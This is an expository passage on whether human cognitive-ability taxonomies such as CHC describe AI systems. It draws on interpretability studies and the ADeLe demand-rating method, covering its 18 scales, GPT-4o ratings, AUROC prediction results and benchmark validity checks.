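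Human brains do not divide neatly along psychologists' categories either. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, the multiple-demand network responds to difficult spatial, verbal and mathematical tasks alike. It supports working memory and attention and is linked to fluid intelligence, functions that CHC divides among several broad abilities. The language network responds to both grammar and word meaning, though Hanna and colleagues cite critics who think this picture of it relies too heavily on brain scans. So a mismatch between CHC and the parts of a model does not by itself show that machines differ from people.

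Models seem to have developed some of the brain's broad divisions without anyone building them in, which is a fair argument for using human categories. Han and colleagues suggest that keeping different computations apart stops them from interfering with one another, both when a model answers and when it learns. If so, any system that solves many kinds of problems might divide in a similar way. A critic can reply that the same components often serve several domains, and that a task's human label is a poor guide to which components it uses. A low score for "working memory" therefore does not yet identify any particular part of a model.

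Separate parts inside a model also do not necessarily produce separate factors, because abilities that improve together from one model to the next form a single factor. Human ability groups could therefore fail to predict how models differ, even if every model had a part corresponding to each group.

### What interpretability can show so far

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, cannot yet list a model's parts and say what each one does. Some have turned to more practical aims. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how one team moved towards testable tasks relevant to safety problems in today's models.

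Researchers can answer narrower questions, such as whether a particular set of neurons matters more for one group of tasks than for another, but they still have to compromise. In 2025, memory and computing requirements limited Hanna and colleagues' search for circuits to models with no more than about 8 billion parameters. Han and colleagues studied much larger models by choosing neurons with an approximation, but they did not show that those neurons were enough to do the tasks. The models in both studies answered without first writing out their reasoning, whereas most leading models now write it out. A model that reasons at length may use the same neurons in a different order, or use different neurons.

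None of these experiments tested CHC's broad abilities directly, but the method of Han and colleagues could. Researchers could find the neurons that matter for one working-memory task, interfere with them, and measure how much performance drops on other working-memory tasks and on tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. They would need to take the same precautions as in a study of test scores, such as varying the task formats. If performance dropped mostly on working-memory tasks, and interfering with the neurons that matter for reasoning left performance on those tasks mostly intact, a low working-memory score could plausibly reflect a weakness in a distinct part of the model.

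## How well ratings of task demands predict what models can do

Researchers don't need to look inside a model to test the defence that ability taxonomies describe tasks. If one question needs more logical reasoning than another, whoever answers it, then rating questions for such demands should help to predict which ones a model will get right. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), including Kyllonen and Hernández-Orallo, tested this in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, using a system called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

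### Eighteen scales

Zhou and colleagues rate every question on 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences, such as maths; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
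| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

The general abilities come partly from human psychology. The team began with Hernández-Orallo's list of 14, which drew partly on Thurstone and CHC. They kept seven that apply to language models and split some of these to get 11. Working memory and processing speed are missing because Zhou and colleagues judged, in a 2025 preprint, that these human categories reveal little about AI. Induction comes under learning and abstraction, and deduction under logical reasoning, so CHC's fluid reasoning has no single counterpart. The knowledge scales follow school subjects, with levels that run roughly from primary school to graduate study.

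Atypicality and volume do not come from psychology. Atypicality is how unlikely a question is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, where a model might have memorised it. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten easy sums in one question give a model more chances to slip than one sum, but the arithmetic is no harder. A further rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

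Each scale has a rubric with levels from 0 to 5+ and three examples for each level. On the abstraction scale, recalling the name of Abraham Lincoln's father is level 0, and continuing the series a, c, e, g is level 1. A level 2 task is to work out what a "brolly" is from a sentence in which someone opens one in the rain. A level 3 task requires learning the meaning and grammar of a made-up word from several sentences, and a level 4 task requires keeping up with a rule that changes during the test.

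To make level 3 in chemistry comparable with level 3 in logic, the team assumed, as a rule of thumb, that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can do a task at level *l*. Nearly everyone can do level 1, one person in ten can do level 2, and one in a hundred can do level 3. The team has not yet checked the levels against people's actual success rates, and the examples don't always fit the rule. For instance, far more than a tenth of English speakers could work out what a brolly is.

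Zhou and colleagues stress that a model's scores do not depend on which other models they test, unlike the results of factor analysis. This is an advantage when the population of models keeps changing. But the scales still depend on human abilities, because the rule of thumb defines a hard task as one that few people can do. A task that is hard for people and easy for machines, such as rotating a shape by a large angle, could get a high rating that doesn't reflect its difficulty for a model.

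### One question from start to finish

Suppose that every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. What follows about A and E? (Nothing does.) ADeLe handles a question like this in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the question together with the rubric for one scale and assigns a level. It repeats this for every scale. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle would be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.
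2. The model under test answers thousands of other questions. To see how it copes with logic, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other scale has a higher level. Otherwise a failure at level 2 in logic might really be a failure at level 5 in chemistry.
3. They plot the model's success rate at each level of logical reasoning and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to reason at length, that level is 4.3.
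4. They compare the ability with the demand. The puzzle is slightly below the model's limit, so the model should have slightly better than an even chance. With a standard curve, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−(4.3 − 4))), or 57%.

The same model has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.2 in abstraction. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, needs only level 2 in quantitative reasoning, level 1 in logic and level 0 in abstraction. The model should therefore do well, and it gets 90.5% of GSM8K right. Problems from OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, need about level 4 on these scales, and sometimes level 5. The model gets only 13.3% of them right.

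Ability scores do not change when a test simply contains more hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of one group of science questions correctly, and its ability score in natural science was 4.3. Including each level-5 question 500 times would have lowered its accuracy to below 40%, but its ability score would still have been 4.3.

The main method for predicting success on a question with several demands is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers train a separate forest for each model on the 19 ratings of each question and the model's record of right and wrong answers, without using the ability scores. One tree might first check whether a question needs more than level 3 in logic and, if so, whether it also needs more than level 2 in applied science. The forest then estimates the model's chance of success on a new question.

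### Can a language model do the rating?

The full set contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, so rating every question on all 18 scales produced almost 290,000 ratings. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any large disagreements until they reached a consensus.

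Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random choices. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least .7. Agreement among the human raters averaged .83 before their discussions, and agreement between GPT-4o and their consensus averaged .86. By the usual formula, a score of .86 means that two ratings typically differ by a little less than one level. Ratings this close can separate easy questions from hard ones, but they can't reliably separate level 3 from level 4.

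GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. Zhou and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that it was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating instead, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to GPT-4o being good at judging what it would find difficult. The predictions for the other models were also about as good as before.

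### Familiar tasks, unseen tasks and unseen benchmarks

The researchers scored the predictions with AUROC, which is how often a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. A predictor that uses only the model's average accuracy gives every question the same chance, so it scores .5.

For GPT-4o, the ADeLe Team report an AUROC of .882 on new questions from tasks in the predictor's training data and .851 on questions from tasks outside it. The table compares the average for all 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones, with two alternatives from the 2025 preprint. One is a random forest that uses a numerical summary of each question's words instead of the ratings. The other is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

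| | Demand ratings | Word summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | .84 | .81 | .84 |
| Unseen tasks | .81 | .74 | .79 |
| Unseen benchmarks | .75 | .48 | .69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict no better than the fine-tuned model, though they need far less computing once GPT-4o has produced them. They predict better on unseen material, which is the important test for the defence. A predictor can do well on familiar tasks by learning that a certain style of question tends to be hard, but that knowledge is of little use on a new benchmark. How much logical reasoning a task demands should still matter there.

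The predicted probabilities of success were also close to the actual success rates, differing on average by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on unseen benchmarks.

The ratings have the smallest advantage for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, where an advantage would be most useful. In predicting o1's results on unseen benchmarks, the ratings scored .710 and the fine-tuned Llama scored .704. Zhou and colleagues think the set has too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail. Some of these models have estimated abilities above 5, but those estimates come from extending the curve beyond the range of difficulty the questions cover.

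The 15 models date from 2023 to early 2025, so even the newest are well behind the current frontier. Testing today's models would require harder questions and higher levels. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for levels 5 to 10+, to be used only on questions that the first rubric rates 5+. But by their rule of thumb, about one person in a billion could do a level-10 task. Nobody could check such a level against human success rates, so researchers would need another way to define difficulty at the top of the scale.

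### Benchmarks that measure something else

Researchers can also use the ratings to check what a benchmark requires. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for a benchmark that claims to measure an ability. Its questions should vary in how much of the ability they require, with an average of at least level 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They should also require little of anything else, averaging below level 2 on every other scale. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions.

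Fourteen of the benchmarks varied enough on at least one scale, but by the ADeLe Team's count, nine of these did not vary enough on any scale they were supposed to measure. One benchmark, made from civil service exams, is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions varied mainly in how much applied and social science they required. A set of medical calculations varied in how much searching through the information each question required.

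Such mismatches can make a model's results look contradictory. The small DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on a set of easier olympiad problems and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers describe both as tests of reasoning. According to the ratings, GPQA needs less reasoning than the olympiad problems but much more knowledge of natural and applied science. Someone who compared only the two scores would learn little about the model's reasoning.

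A benchmark made up entirely of level-4 logic puzzles would fail the first condition because its questions all demand the same level of reasoning, even though a model would have to reason to do well. Saying that a benchmark "does not measure logical reasoning" therefore means only that it cannot distinguish between different levels of logical reasoning.

These findings help defenders of human categories in one respect. Several studies that tested whether models' abilities group together as human abilities do relied on existing benchmarks. If the labels on benchmarks are unreliable, some of the failures to find those groups may be due to the labels rather than the categories.

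### Which scales do the work

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues repeated the predictions with fewer ratings. They also had GPT-4o give each question a single rating for difficulty, from 1 to 5. The average AUROCs were:

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | .84 | .81 | .75 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | .83 | .80 | .73 |
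| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | .74 | .70 | .64 |
| The six most predictive | .81 | .78 | .74 |
| One rating of difficulty | .73 | .70 | .70 |

The ability and knowledge scales predict performance nearly as well without the other three ratings as with them. On their own, those three predict performance on unseen benchmarks less well than a single rating of difficulty. This favours the more psychological scales, although the comparison is between 16 ratings and three.

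The last row supports a detailed taxonomy less. On unseen benchmarks, a single difficulty rating gives about four fifths of the improvement over chance that all 19 ratings give. Much of what carries over to a new benchmark therefore seems to be general difficulty. The separate scales may partly measure the same thing, since ratings for abstraction correlate above .8 with ratings on two other scales.

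The most predictive scales also differ between families of models. Logical reasoning ranks second for Meta's Llama models and fifth for OpenAI's, but it is not in the top ten for the DeepSeek models. Part of this difference may be chance, because a random forest can use either of two highly correlated scales. Another possible reason is that logic errors seldom cause the DeepSeek models to fail, since their developer trained them to reason.

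The ability scores fit that explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason at length scored clearly higher in logical and quantitative reasoning, even when they were small. Knowledge and reasoning can therefore vary separately across models, as defenders of human categories would expect. The reasoning models also did better at understanding other minds, but that result rests on only about 300 questions.

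### Workplace tasks and expert judgement

Researchers have begun to use the method with other lists of abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, studied office and other work and rated benchmark questions on a different set of 18 scales. These cover memory, executive control, objects and space, and social and communicative abilities. They include working memory, which the earlier team had left out. Several people, including Hernández-Orallo, worked on both studies, so the change does not reflect a dispute between rival groups.

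Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems in this way. They then asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was to their work, and combined these ratings with the profiles to score how well each system suits a job. They argue that employees are well placed to describe what their own work requires, but not to judge what an AI system can do. Job descriptions also go out of date more slowly than opinions about AI.

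The employees rated how important each ability is to a job, not how much of it the job needs. A receptionist and a hostage negotiator might both rate understanding other people as their most important ability, though the negotiator needs far more of it. A system with moderate social ability could get the same credit for both jobs. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure whether a system is good enough, and recommend using them to decide which tasks to try out first. O*NET, the US occupational database, avoids this problem by collecting ratings of both importance and level.

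The AI systems' scores varied more across abilities than across model families, and the jobs tended to need the same core abilities. The scores may therefore be more useful for showing which abilities AI lacks than for matching a particular system to a particular job.

The OECD published AI capability indicators with their own taxonomy in June 2025. According to the ADeLe Team, experts assign the levels by judgement rather than calculating them from test results. The team consider their own approach more robust but accept that the OECD's is simpler and useful to policymakers. Expert judgement can also take account of abilities that have no good tests. But an expert-assigned level does not by itself predict success on any particular question, so it is much harder to prove wrong. To test the indicators as Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe, the OECD would have to specify which tasks a system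 at each level should pass, then test systems on those tasks.

### Are the categories interchangeable?

The ADeLe Team think that the choice between the several taxonomies in use "is not that relevant", provided that researchers then build predictive models and select the scales that matter for each AI system and set of tasks. If they are right, ADeLe's success is weak support for its particular categories.

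The choice must matter to some extent. Zhou and colleagues also tried Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to grade questions from simple recall up to evaluation, and a list of six common uses of AI, such as summarising and technical help. Predictions based on either one had an average AUROC of .66 on familiar tasks, compared with .73 for a single rating of difficulty. But both gave the predictor much less information than ADeLe's 19 ratings. The team's remark is more plausible for lists that are about equally detailed.

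Simple arithmetic shows why such lists might do equally well. Suppose the scales for logical and quantitative reasoning were replaced by their sum and their difference. A question rated 4 for logic and 1 for quantitative reasoning would then be rated 5 and 3. A psychologist would not recognise either new scale as an ability, but the old ratings can be recovered, since half of 5 + 3 is 4 and half of 5 − 3 is 1. The new scales contain exactly the same information, so a flexible predictor with enough data should do about as well with them.

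Accurate predictions show that the ratings, taken together, contain information about how hard tasks are for models. This supports the defence, because the ratings describe tasks in ordinary human terms and still predict machine performance on unseen benchmarks. But accurate predictions do not show that "logical reasoning" is a better unit than some mixture of logic and arithmetic.

Another claim in the defence is that a demand means the same for every solver. The main results do not test this, because the researchers fit a separate predictor to each model. They came closer to testing it with a fixed formula that compares each model's 18 abilities with a question's 18 demands and treats all models alike. Its average AUROC was .757, compared with .838 for the separate predictors on the same questions. So a common rule works moderately well, but predictions are less accurate when they ignore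 how models differ in their response to the same demands.

To find out whether human categories matter, researchers could compare three sets of scales on the same questions, with the same number of scales and levels in each:

- Human-derived scales, such as the broad abilities of CHC.
- Machine-native scales, such as serial depth, how rare the required facts are in training text, how many separate skills the answer combines, and whether the model can copy the answer from its input.
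- Random scales. Researchers could cut the human rubrics into separate descriptions, shuffle them and assemble new rubrics, each with a little logic, a little chemistry and a little social understanding.

The baseline would be a single difficulty rating. The main test should use unseen benchmarks and models released after the researchers fixed the scales.

A random forest trained on thousands of examples may be able to undo the shuffling, which would hide any advantage of the human categories. Researchers should therefore also use a simple predictor that only adds up weighted ratings, and train it on perhaps 50 of a model's answers. If logical reasoning is a good category, a few failures on logic puzzles should be enough to predict failures on other logic puzzles, but not when the scale is shuffled.

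The researchers would also have to check how reliably the rater applies each set of scales. GPT-4o was trained on text written by people, so it may rate questions more reliably for "critical thinking" than for serial depth. Human scales could then predict performance better because the rater applies them more reliably, not because they fit the models. For serial depth, the researchers could avoid this problem by counting the steps in a known method for solving each question.

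Suppose that on unseen benchmarks the difficulty rating scored .70, the random scales .74 and the human scales .75. The human categories would then be little more than convenient names, and a tester could choose whichever list was easiest to explain. If the random scales instead scored no better than .70, the human categories would be capturing something about what makes tasks hard for models. The machine-native scales might still predict better than either. If adding them to the human scales improved the predictions, a good taxonomy for AI would need both.
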